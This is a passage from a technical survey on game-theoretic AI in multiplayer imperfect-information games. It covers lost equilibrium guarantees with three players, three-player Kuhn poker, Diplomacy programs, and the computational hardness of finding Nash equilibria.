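Sonawane and Chheda observe that programs for poker, chess and Go deal almost exclusively with two-player games. The rules of chess and Go require two players. Poker usually has more, but researchers mostly worked on the two-player form, called heads-up.

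This history also shaped the games with hidden information. Of the 21 that OpenSpiel lists for exactly two players, five are chess, Go, Hex or tic-tac-toe with the opponent's pieces or moves hidden. Hiding them is an easy way to turn a familiar game into an imperfect-information game without changing the number of players. Four of Rudolph and colleagues' five games are of this kind. The researchers chose them partly because OpenSpiel already supported most of them and earlier papers had used them. These reasons are sensible, but they also make the next study likely to use two-player games.

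### Should researchers stay at two for now?

Researchers have a reasonable case for keeping benchmarks at two players. Rudolph and colleagues describe a literature in which many papers claimed the best results while even specialists were often unsure which methods worked. If evaluation was this unreliable with two players, the easiest setting, adding more could make it worse. A poor result in a three-player game might mean that the program learned badly or that the researchers chose the wrong goal for it.

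Two-player games can also still be hard to measure. Shadarevian and colleagues could not solve 23 of their 50 games, and they could score individual decisions against perfect play in only two of the 16 games in the hardest third.

These are good reasons to keep the two-player benchmarks, but they don't justify leaving out small multiplayer games that already have exact scores. Li and colleagues included three such games among their eighteen. These took little work to include and gave some indication of whether the algorithm worked with more than two players.

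More two-player games would not provide that information. Shadarevian and colleagues found that their ranking of language models carried over to six new games, including a market and a negotiation, with a correlation of 0.95. This is evidence of general skill, but all six games had two players. They also found that reasoning about the opponent did not measurably help, perhaps because each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier matches.

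Some decisions don't occur with two players. In two-player Kuhn poker, calling a bet always ends the hand. With three players, someone may still act after the call, so the caller has to consider what that person will do, and a bluff works only if both opponents fold. One player's mistake may also make a second player lose chips to the third. A two-player zero-sum benchmark cannot test how well a program copes with that.

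## What guarantee is lost when a third player joins?

An equilibrium strategy is safe in a two-player zero-sum game because the opponent can't gain by being the only one to change strategy, and the player loses only what the opponent gains.

The second half of this argument fails with three players. Suppose player 2 leaves an equilibrium of a zero-sum game while players 1 and 3 keep their strategies. Player 2's payoff cannot rise, so the combined payoff of players 1 and 3 cannot fall. But player 1's payoff may still fall if player 3's rises by at least as much. If players 2 and 3 both change strategies, the equilibrium gives player 1 no protection, because its definition only covers changes by a single player. Schmid points out that players may gain by deviating together even when none can gain alone.

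### Offense-Defense

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, show the problem in a small game named Offense-Defense. Player A either relaxes or defends. Players B and C each attack either A or the other attacker. With a stake of one point, the rules are:

- An attack on A wins a point from A if A relaxes, and nothing if A defends.
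- If B attacks C while C is attacking A, B wins a point from C. The same holds with B and C swapped.
- If B and C attack each other, or both attack A, neither wins anything from the other.

The table gives the payoffs to A, B and C, in that order.

| B attacks | C attacks | A relaxes | A defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | B | −1, 0, 1 | 0, −1, 1 |
| C | A | −1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
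| A | A | −2, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose A relaxes while B and C attack each other, so everyone gets zero. A gains nothing by defending, since nobody is attacking A. If B alone switches to attacking A, B wins a point from A but loses one to C, and still ends up with zero. The same is true of C. No player can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

But if B and C both attack A, A loses two points, twice the stake, and the attackers win one each. They don't need to agree on a plan. B can switch to attacking A first and still get zero. C then gets one point whether it keeps attacking B or joins the attack on A. A can therefore lose two points through two changes, neither of which lowers the payoff of the player who makes it.

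MacQueen and Wright measure this danger by a player's vulnerability, which is how far the player's payoff can fall below its value in the profile when the other players change their strategies. For player *i* in a profile *s*, it is

$$\text{Vul}_i(s,S')=u_i(s)-\min_{s'\in S'}u_i(s_i,s')$$

where *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the player's expected payoff, *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the player's own strategy, and *S′* is the set of strategies that the others might use. If B and C may do anything, A's vulnerability is 0 − (−2) = 2. A smaller set *S′* expresses an assumption about the opponents, for example that they also learned by self-play. The definition assumes that the others randomise independently of each other. In a two-player zero-sum game, both players have a vulnerability of zero in every equilibrium.

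A could have avoided the danger by defending, which guarantees zero. In equilibrium, A can defend while B and C attack each other, but it can also relax with any probability *p*, which gives it a vulnerability of 2*p*. These equilibria all have the same payoffs and a Nash gap (the largest best-response gain of any player) of zero. A benchmark that scores programs by their best-response gains would therefore rate the safest and most dangerous equilibria equally. A program that learns by self-play may also have no reason to defend, because relaxing earns the same payoff while B and C attack each other.

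A is not protected even though the game has a simple structure, with each payoff being the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games (a polymatrix game).

### Which equilibrium are the others playing?

In a three-player game, a player can lose even if each player follows an equilibrium. Ge and colleagues use a voting game that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Each of three players picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone scores zero. Otherwise, the two in the majority win half a point each and the third player loses a point.

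Everyone picking 0 is one equilibrium, and everyone picking 1 is another. A player who has learned the first loses a point every round when playing with two players who have learned the second. Each player is using an equilibrium strategy, but the combination is not an equilibrium, because the odd one out would gain by switching. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem.

Randomising only halves the loss. A player who picks 0 or 1 at random with equal probability loses half a point on average against two opponents who always pick the same number as each other, and no strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

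Cautious play and equilibrium play are therefore different goals with three players, although they coincide in two-player zero-sum games. A player can still look for the strategy with the best worst case by treating the opponents as one enemy. This works well in Offense-Defense, because a player gives up nothing by defending. In the voting game, it guarantees only that the player loses no more than half a point, whereas every player gets zero when all three settle on the same number.

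These problems arise even in zero-sum games because three-player zero-sum games include every difficulty of two-player general-sum games. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) explains that any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who makes no decisions and pays whatever the other two receive. For example, if two friends must choose between the theatre and football, adding this third player makes the payoffs sum to zero, but the friends still have to guess each other's choice.

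### Moving chips between the other two players

Both examples so far are artificial, but similar effects occur in three-player Kuhn poker. Szafron and colleagues ran a version of CFR with different random seeds, studied the strategies it produced, and worked out a family of equilibria, which they proved correct.

The first player always checks at the start in these equilibria. The second player may then bluff with a Jack or a Queen, the two lowest of the four cards. Let *β* be the larger of the two bluffing probabilities, which can be anything from zero to one quarter. The expected payoffs in chips per hand are

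$$u_1=-\tfrac{1}{24}\left(\tfrac12+\beta\right),\qquad u_2=-\tfrac{1}{48},\qquad u_3=\tfrac{1}{24}\left(1+\beta\right)$$

The second player's payoff does not depend on *β*, but the other two do.

| Player | Second player never bluffs (*β* = 0) | Second player bluffs a quarter of the time (*β* = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.0208 | −0.0313 |
| Second | −0.0208 | −0.0208 |
| Third | 0.0417 | 0.0521 |

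By bluffing more, the second player can increase the first player's losses by half without reducing its own winnings, and the third player wins the difference. The second player has to adjust the rest of its strategy to match. For example, after the first player checks, it checks an Ace at *β* = 0 and always bets the Ace at the top of the range. The other two players can keep the same strategies throughout, and the profile remains an equilibrium. The first player can't prevent the extra loss within this family of equilibria, because its own strategy is the same in all of them.

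The amount is small, at most 1/96 of a chip per hand, but it can arise without collusion or mistakes. Unlike two-player Kuhn poker, the three-player game therefore has no single value that a program can aim for in a given seat.

Other small poker games have the same property. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) finds it in an even smaller three-player game when the pot is large enough, and notes that it could matter when the same people play repeatedly. A player could, for instance, use it to reward one opponent and punish the other. Szafron and colleagues mention an earlier poker example designed to have this property, whereas in Kuhn poker it arises from ordinary rules.

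The family also has an equilibrium selection problem. In some of the equilibria, the third player bluffs with a Jack after two checks, and in others with a Queen. A second player who expects bluffs with a Jack can reasonably call with a Queen some of the time. In an example from Szafron and colleagues, the second player makes this call one time in eight if the first player has folded, but the third player bluffs only with a Queen. When the second player holds the Queen, the third player must be betting with an Ace, so the call always loses. The second player's average loss rises from 1/48 to 1/32 of a chip per hand, even though every player is using a strategy from some equilibrium.

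A second player who bluffs equally often with a Jack and a Queen never loses more than 1/48, and a third player who never bluffs with a Jack always wins at least 1/24. These guarantees hold only if the opponents also choose their strategies from the family of equilibria. Szafron and colleagues left open whether three-player Kuhn poker has equilibria outside it.

### Equilibrium strategies against student programs

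An equilibrium strategy may still play well without the guarantee. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales tested one of the safer strategies from the family against ten programs that students had written for a class. The students' methods included neural networks, CFR, hand-written rules and models of the opponents.

Every group of three programs played matches of 3,000 hands. The researchers repeated each match in all six seating orders, with the same cards in each seat, so that no program could profit from better cards. They ran ten sets of these six matches for every group, so each program played 8.1 million hands.

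The equilibrium program came first, with about 281,000 chips. The best three student programs won 254,000, 232,000 and 225,000, and the worst lost 956,000. A second strategy from the other end of the safer range scored almost exactly the same as the first. (The published totals for the eleven programs add up to a loss of about 177,000 chips, although they should add up to zero, and the paper does not explain why. The difference is larger than the winner's lead.)

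Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, ran a similar tournament with ten class programs, three equilibrium strategies and a new program that adapts to its opponents. The new program starts with ten candidate strategies for each opponent in each seat, all random variations on an equilibrium strategy. After every hand, it gives more weight to the candidates that fit the observed play. It plays an equilibrium strategy for the first 100 hands, then a best response to the weighted average of the candidates.

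| Program | Chips won per 1,000 hands |
|---|---|
| Opponent-modelling program | 48 |
| Equilibrium, lower end of the safer range | 37 |
| Equilibrium, middle of the range | 35 |
| Best two class programs | 34 and 33 |
| Equilibrium, upper end of the range | 30 |
| Other eight class programs | 22 down to −172 |

The standard errors are between 0.4 and 0.6, too small for luck to explain the adaptive program's lead. Its success still depended on equilibrium theory. When the researchers centred its initial guesses on random play instead of an equilibrium, it lost 54 chips per 1,000 hands and finished second to last.

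Two class programs outscored the equilibrium strategy taken from the upper end of the range. As published, that strategy isn't quite an equilibrium, because it always calls with a King when the first player bets, while the formulas of Szafron and colleagues allow this at most 15 times in 16. A first player could exploit the difference by betting an Ace, but would gain only about five chips per 1,000 hands.

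Both tournaments suggest that an equilibrium strategy is a good choice against a mixed group of independent programs, but they provide little evidence about the lost guarantee. In the second tournament, one very weak program supplied almost two thirds of the chips the winners collected, so the scores mostly measure how well each program profits from bad play. The scores are also averages over many pairs of opponents, which would hide a pair that did serious damage to a third player, and no program was trying to do such damage.

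Small games may also understate the danger. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) measured how much one player, or two acting together, could gain by deviating from the average strategies that standard regret-based learning produces. The gain increased with the size of the game.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. In the "no-press" version, players are not allowed to talk to each other. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is proportional to the square of the number of centres they control.

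In Diplomacy, everyone sees the whole board. The game is difficult partly because moves are simultaneous. All players write down their orders before anyone reveals them, so a predictable player is easy to beat. Alliances also make the game difficult, because only one player can win, but winning almost always requires help from others. For example, a unit can support another player's attack, but only if the supporting order exactly matches the attack.

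In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10<sup>20</sup> possible sets of orders per turn, so one neural network generates a short list for each player and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA then approximates an equilibrium for that single turn and trains both networks on the result. It also tries small changes to the orders of neighbouring units to find moves that the first network leaves out.

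The researchers first tested DORA on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the map and the rules. They invited several of the variant's top players and let them practise against DORA as much as they liked. DORA then won all 13 official games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side. Corrected for luck, its overall score was 78%.

DORA was still far from an equilibrium. A program trained to beat it won about 90% of the time, or 86% when DORA searched for extra moves during play. So a program can beat the best humans without having found a safe strategy.

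In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. A program that does as well as its opponents scores one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and plans one turn ahead. The "human-started" program used DORA's basic training method but began from networks trained on human games and kept proposing human-like moves throughout training.

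| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

The last two rows show two DORA programs that came from the same method and differed only in their random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other. A difference in skill cannot explain this, since the stronger program should then have done well among copies of the weaker one.

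Bakhtin and colleagues think the runs reached different equilibria. Two players who want to attack a third have to settle which of them attacks, which supports, and where. As in the voting game, though on a much larger scale, any choice can work if everyone expects it, but a player who expects a different one sends useless orders.

The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody could check whether either run had reached an equilibrium. Neural networks also tend to play worse in unfamiliar positions, which could produce a similar pattern. But DORA coped well with unfamiliar human play in the two-player variant, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Adding a third player doesn't always cause such trouble, since self-play without human data produced Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker.

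### Staying close to human play

If success depends on what the other players expect, a program that will play with people should learn what people expect. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built a successor named Diplodocus on this idea. They first trained a network to imitate human games. During self-play, each player then maximises not just its expected payoff *u* but

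$$u_i(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

Here *π* is the strategy profile, *π*<sub>*i*</sub> is the player's own strategy, and *τ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the strategy that imitates human play. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far *π*<sub>*i*</sub> is from *τ*<sub>*i*</sub> and is zero if they are identical. A player with a large *λ* therefore stays close to human play, while one with a small *λ* can pursue the highest payoff.

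Real players differ in how carefully they calculate, so Diplodocus draws each player's *λ* at random, usually from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, to predict what everyone might do. It then uses the smallest value to choose its own move. It is therefore searching for a strong reply to a mix of more and less human-like opponents.

Starting from human play is not enough without the penalty. A program that began with human-trained networks and then learned without the penalty drifted away from human habits as training went on. In games among a mixed group of programs, it scored 15%, while two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and DORA scored 13%.

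The main test was a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six humans, who knew a program was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid people by the hour instead of by results to discourage collusion. Four programs played 50 games each. One of them, BRBot, had learned a best response to the imitation of human play.

| Player | Average score | Rank by Elo rating |
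|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked human (13 games) | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. The company running the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Three expert players, who did not know which program was which, each judged one of the two Diplodocus versions to be the strongest program, and each said they would most like to cooperate with one of the two.

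DORA's 13% is about an equal share, so self-play alone produced an average player against humans. In the two-player variant, the same approach had beaten top players decisively. Most of the improvement over DORA probably came from knowing how people play, because BRBot scored ten points more than DORA, while Diplodocus's more elaborate method added only another three or four, a difference within the margin of error.

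## How hard is it to compute an equilibrium for three or more players?

Linear programming finds an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game quickly. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every three-player game, and there is good evidence that none exists. Restricting to zero-sum games doesn't help, because any two-player game, even one that isn't zero-sum, can be rewritten as a three-player zero-sum game.

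### Adding a player who does nothing

Recall that a third player who makes no decisions can make any two-player game zero-sum by paying whatever the other two receive. If the original payoffs are *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, this player's payoff is

$$u_3(x,y)=-u_1(x,y)-u_2(x,y)$$

Players 1 and 2 have the same strategies and payoffs as before, so their best-response gains are unchanged. The third player has no other strategy to switch to, so that player's gain is always zero. A profile of the new game is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the strategies of players 1 and 2 are an equilibrium of the old game. The same is true of approximate equilibria, because the Nash gap is the same in both games.

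The conversion takes almost no work, since it adds only one number per outcome. A fast method for all three-player zero-sum games would therefore also solve every two-player game, zero-sum or not. The same conversion turns any *n*-player game into a zero-sum game with *n* + 1 players.

Some special classes of multiplayer zero-sum games, including zero-sum polymatrix games, remain easy to solve, but even these can become hard when play moves through a series of states. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) uses a related construction to turn two-player games with multiple states into three-player zero-sum ones. It shows that even a coarse correlated equilibrium is hard to find if players must follow the same rule whenever they return to a state.

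### What PPAD-completeness means

Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete. A fast method for an NP-complete problem would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. But NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out, the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes, so the difficulty lies in finding one.

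Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for problems of this kind. Solving one is like searching a huge network of numbered places joined by one-way roads. Each place has at most one road in and one road out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. We know one place where a line starts, and we have a short program that gives the next and previous place for any number. The line must end somewhere, and the task is to find an end.

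If the numbers have 100 binary digits, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> places, and following the line could take almost that many steps. Nobody knows a shortcut that always works. PPAD contains every problem that we can translate efficiently into the problem of finding the end of such a line. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if the translation also works in the other direction, so that a fast method for solving it would find the end of any such line.

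Finding an equilibrium is a problem of this kind. The Lemke-Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games, follows such a line from an artificial starting point to an equilibrium. The converse, that every problem of this kind can be reduced to finding an equilibrium, is harder to prove because it requires constructing games whose equilibria encode a computation.

One building block multiplies two numbers. Three players each choose "stop" or "go", and they go with probabilities *X*, *Y* and *Z*. A fourth player earns *XY* on average by stopping and *Z* by going. The third player earns a reward for doing the opposite of the fourth. If *Z* were larger than *XY*, the fourth player would go, so the third would stop and *Z* would be zero. If *Z* were smaller than *XY*, the fourth player would stop, so the third would go and *Z* would be one. Both cases are contradictory, so *Z* equals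 *XY* in every equilibrium. Similar blocks add and compare numbers, and enough of them together can simulate the program that describes the network.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou used this idea to prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete with four or more players. According to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to three players, as did Daskalakis and Papadimitriou independently. Chen and Deng then proved it for two players, which surprised many researchers. (The proofs for three or more players allow a tiny error, for reasons explained below.)

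Allowing approximate equilibria doesn't remove the difficulty. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) presents a stronger theorem that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game remains PPAD-complete even if the permitted Nash gap shrinks only as an inverse power of the game's size. By the dummy-player argument, three-player zero-sum games are at least this hard.

Dividing the players into two teams may not make an equilibrium easier to compute if teammates randomise independently. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that one problem of this type is PPAD-complete. The proof relies on interactions among three independent players on the same side, so the result doesn't cover two-against-two games.

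### Why three players can need irrational probabilities

General two-player games are already hard, but a third player adds another difficulty. If players 2 and 3 choose actions *j* and *k* with probabilities *y*<sub>*j*</sub> and *z*<sub>*k*</sub>, player 1's expected payoff from action *i* is

$$\sum_{j,k} y_j z_k\,u_1(i,j,k)$$

In equilibrium, a player who randomises between two actions must get the same expected payoff from both. With two players, this condition is a linear equation because each term contains only one unknown probability. If all payoffs are fractions, the game therefore has an equilibrium whose probabilities are also fractions. With three players, the equations contain products of the two opponents' probabilities, so their solutions can involve square roots.

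A small game shows how this happens. Three players each choose "in" or "out", and staying out pays nothing. The payoffs for going in are:

- Player 1 pays 1 point, pays another if player 3 is in, and receives 3 if player 2 is in.
- Player 2 receives 1 point, receives another if player 3 is in, and pays 3 if player 1 is in.
- Player 3 receives 2 points, but pays 9 if players 1 and 2 are both in.

Let *p*, *q* and *r* be the probabilities that players 1, 2 and 3 go in. Their average payoffs from going in are

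$$3q-1-r,\qquad 1+r-3p,\qquad 2-9pq$$

Player 1 must randomise in equilibrium. If player 1 always went in, player 2 would stay out, and player 1 would then prefer to stay out too. If player 1 always stayed out, player 2 would go in, and player 1 would then prefer to go in too. For player 1 to randomise, 3*q* must equal 1 + *r*. This puts *q* between one third and two thirds, so player 2 also randomises, which requires 3*p* = 1 + *r*.

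Player 3's average payoff from going in is then 2 − (1 + *r*)². This is positive if player 3 never goes in and negative if player 3 always does, so player 3 also has to randomise. In the only equilibrium, (1 + *r*)² = 2, so *r* is √2 − 1, or about 0.414, and *p* and *q* are both √2/3, or about 0.471. These probabilities are irrational, so no computer can write them as exact fractions.

John Nash noticed in his original work on equilibria that a simplified three-person poker game has an equilibrium with irrational probabilities. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) cites a much more general result by Bubelis, that any real root of any polynomial in one variable can appear, after rescaling, as a probability in an equilibrium of some three-player game. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) shows the same change in certain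 games that move through a series of states, where the two-player versions always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities but some three-player versions have only an irrational one.

### Almost an equilibrium, or near one?

Since a program can't always write down an exact equilibrium, it has to approximate. It can look for a profile with a small Nash gap, in which nobody can gain much by switching, or for one whose probabilities are all close to those of a true equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis show that these two goals can be very different with three players.

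In some games with three or more players, a profile can be far from the only equilibrium even when its Nash gap is so small that writing it in binary takes exponentially many digits. A player in that profile may almost always choose an action that they would almost never choose at the equilibrium. In two-player games, a gap small enough to guarantee that a profile is close to an equilibrium can always be written with a manageable number of digits.

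Finding a profile near an equilibrium also appears to be harder. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that estimating even one equilibrium probability in a three-player game, to within any fixed error below one half, is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem. That problem asks whether a sum such as √*a* + √*b* + √*c* is at most a given whole number. The two sides can be extremely close, and whether the problem is in NP has been an open question since the 1970s. Knowing which actions the players use in equilibrium doesn't help, although in a two-player game it makes the rest of the computation easy.

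Benchmarks normally measure the Nash gap or the sum of the gains, so this result doesn't invalidate their scores. A small gap limits how much any player could gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. But two programs with tiny gaps may have learned completely different strategies, and neither is necessarily close to an equilibrium.

Questions about payoffs also become harder. In a two-player zero-sum game, finding one equilibrium is enough to know the players' payoffs in every equilibrium. With three players, it is very hard to decide whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a certain payoff, even if the game is zero-sum. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves that this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

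In *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, Nash and Shapley studied another small game that can lack a single value. The game has two kinds of hands and one bet size. It has a well-defined value when the ante is no larger than the bet or more than four times the bet, but it has none in at least two cases in between.

### Solving three-player Kuhn poker exactly

Despite these results, researchers can solve some small multiplayer games to very high accuracy. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) uses the sequence form described earlier to write the conditions for an equilibrium as equations. It then uses a commercial solver, Gurobi, to search for numbers that satisfy them.

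Suppose player 1's sequence *i* ends with an action at information set *I*. Let *x*<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability of that sequence and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> its contribution from hands that end without another decision by player 1. The conditions are

$$\lambda_I=c_i+\sum_{J}\lambda_J+r_i,\qquad x_i r_i=0,\qquad x_i\ge 0,\; r_i\ge 0$$

Here *λ*<sub>*I*</sub> is the value of playing as well as possible from *I*, weighted by how likely chance and the other players are to lead to *I*. The sum covers the information sets that player 1 may face next. The slack *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much worse the action is than the best one. Since *x*<sub>*i*</sub>*r*<sub>*i*</sub> must be zero, the player either never uses the sequence or loses nothing by using it. If this holds for every player, everyone is playing a best response, so the profile is an equilibrium.

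Three-player Kuhn poker gives 249 unknowns. The system is nonlinear because *c*<sub>*i*</sub> contains products of the opponents' probabilities. Gurobi gives each unknown a range and replaces each product with linear bounds that hold throughout those ranges. If this easier problem has no solution, Gurobi discards that combination of ranges. Otherwise it splits a range into smaller ones, where the bounds are tighter, and repeats the process.

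Ganzfried first removed actions that players don't need in equilibrium, such as calling with a Jack or folding an Ace. Gurobi then solved the game in 2.5 seconds. Without this simplification, it found no solution in 24 hours.

The only other method that worked was the "logit" method in Gambit, a standard software package for game theory. It starts with players who choose almost at random, gradually makes them more sensitive to payoffs, and follows the path towards an equilibrium. On the simplified game, it reached an equilibrium in which the third player wins about 0.048 chips per hand, compared with 0.042 in the one Gurobi found.

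Ganzfried also found that Gurobi's solution is outside the family of equilibria that Szafron and colleagues described. It differs from one of those equilibria only in situations that never arise when everyone follows the solution, so the payoffs are the same.

### Limiting the search

The 24-hour failure had a fairly simple remedy. The original program set no upper bound on the slacks and no bounds on the values *λ*, so Gurobi's linear bounds on the products were weak. In 2026, Ganzfried derived finite bounds that don't exclude any equilibrium.

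Each slack *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is at most the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the game. A strategy that uses sequence *i* with certainty earns at most *V* − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *V* is the payoff of player 1's best response. *V* can't exceed the best payoff, and no strategy can earn less than the worst. In three-player Kuhn poker, a player can win at most four chips and lose at most two, so no slack exceeds six. Similar reasoning limits every *λ* to between −170 and 170.

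With these limits, Gurobi solved the full game in seconds. The fastest run limited only *λ* and took 0.64 seconds. Limiting only the slacks took 1.8 seconds, but applying both limits took 16.3. Tighter limits, calculated separately for different parts of the game, helped in some combinations and hurt in others. Narrower ranges change how the solver searches, which can slow it down. Ganzfried timed one run per setting on a single game, so the ranking of the settings may not hold for other games. The benefit of having some limit is clearer, because all eight limited versions succeeded while the unlimited one found nothing in five minutes.

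### Reducing the gains step by step

Adding a fifth card to the deck increases the number of information sets only from 48 to 60, but it was enough to defeat the exact solver. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, therefore gives up exactness. The method tries to minimise NashConv, the sum of all players' best-response gains:

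$$\Phi(x)=\sum_i\left[\max_{z_i}u_i(z_i,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\right]$$

where *x*<sub>−*i*</sub> stands for the strategies of everyone except player *i*. The program starts with uniform strategies and repeats four steps.

1. Compute a best response for each player with a linear program.
2. Treat those best responses as fixed, and calculate how small changes in each player's strategy would affect the sum.
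3. Move every strategy a small distance in the direction that reduces the sum.
4. Replace any invalid result, such as one with negative probabilities, with the nearest valid strategy.

The program could minimise the Nash gap directly, but the gap depends only on the player with the largest gain, who can change from one step to the next. The sum of all players' gains varies more smoothly. In the five-card game, minimising the sum led to a Nash gap of 0.0016, compared with 0.0236 from minimising the gap itself.

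| Method | Version of three-player Kuhn poker | Time or rounds | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program | 4 cards, simplified | 2.5 seconds | 1.4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> |
| Quadratic program | 4 cards | no solution in 24 hours | – |
| Gambit's logit method | 4 cards, simplified | 43 seconds | 1.7 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Gambit's logit method | 4 cards | 2.6 minutes | not measured |
| Quadratic program with limits | 4 cards | 0.6 to 16 seconds | below 10<sup>−12</sup> |
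| Quadratic program with limits | 5 cards | no solution in 8 hours | – |
| Projected exploitability descent | 5 cards | 20,000 rounds | 0.0016 |

The new method improves steadily but slowly. With six cards, CFR did better throughout the run, and so did fictitious play, in which players respond to the average of each other's past strategies. The best results came from running 1,000 rounds of fictitious play and then improving the best profile so far by projected exploitability descent, which brought the Nash gap well below 10<sup>−4</sup>.

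This isn't guaranteed to work in other games. The sum can have low points that aren't equilibria, where no small step reduces it further. The tests covered only variants of Kuhn poker, and according to Ganzfried, three-player Leduc is already too large to store explicitly in the form the method requires.

### What worst-case hardness implies

PPAD-completeness concerns the hardest games of each size. The games in the proofs simulate computer programs, and there is no particular reason to expect poker to resemble them. The theory also doesn't determine how long a particular game takes to solve. For example, a better formulation cut the time to solve three-player Kuhn poker from more than a day to under a second.

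Typical small games can be much easier than the worst case. *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2020) tested a similar solver on games with random payoffs and no hidden information. With three players and five actions each, the solver took 0.9 seconds on average, while an earlier method had failed to solve any such game within 15 minutes. But with five players and three actions each, the new solver ran out of time in 58% of games. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer, 2026) reports a substantially faster method.

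If some version of self-play quickly found near-equilibria in every three-player zero-sum game, it could be used to solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Assuming that PPAD-complete problems are as hard as they seem, no such version exists. Researchers can therefore expect fast methods with guarantees only for special classes of games or for easier goals than Nash equilibrium.

Researchers can still score programs on multiplayer games, because checking whether a strategy profile is an equilibrium is much easier than finding one. They can measure a program's Nash gap exactly even in a game that nobody has solved, if the game tree is small enough to search.

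## What does self-play find in multiplayer games?

With three or more players, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the programs' average strategies may not form an equilibrium when each program plays its own independently. In three-player Leduc poker, however, self-play still comes very close to a Nash equilibrium. With the best algorithm so far, no player could gain more than about a millionth of a chip per hand by changing strategy alone.

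### What low regret guarantees

Suppose several programs have trained together for many rounds, and each has an average regret of at most *ε*. Imagine a mediator who picks one of those rounds at random and tells every player to use their strategy from that round. Let *μ* be the resulting distribution over strategy profiles *s*. A player's average regret is what they would have gained by using one fixed strategy *x′* in every round, so low regret means that for every player *i* and every *x′*

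$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[u_i(x',s_{-i})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[u_i(s)\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

where *s*<sub>−*i*</sub> stands for the other players' strategies. This inequality is the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium, with an error of *ε*. No player can gain more than *ε* by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator.

A traffic light is a mediator of this kind. Self-play has no such device, but as MacQueen and Wright explain, the players' shared history has the same effect. The programs adjusted to each other during training, so some combinations of strategies occurred often and others never did.

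After training, a program has to play without the mediator. It uses its average strategy, which records how often it took each action but not what the other players were doing at the time.

### How averaging can destroy an equilibrium

In one three-player zero-sum game, players 1 and 2 each show heads or tails. Without seeing the coins, player 3 either passes or bets that they differ. If player 3 passes, everyone gets zero. If player 3 bets and is right, player 3 wins two points and the others lose one each. If the bet is wrong, player 3 loses one point and the others win half a point each.

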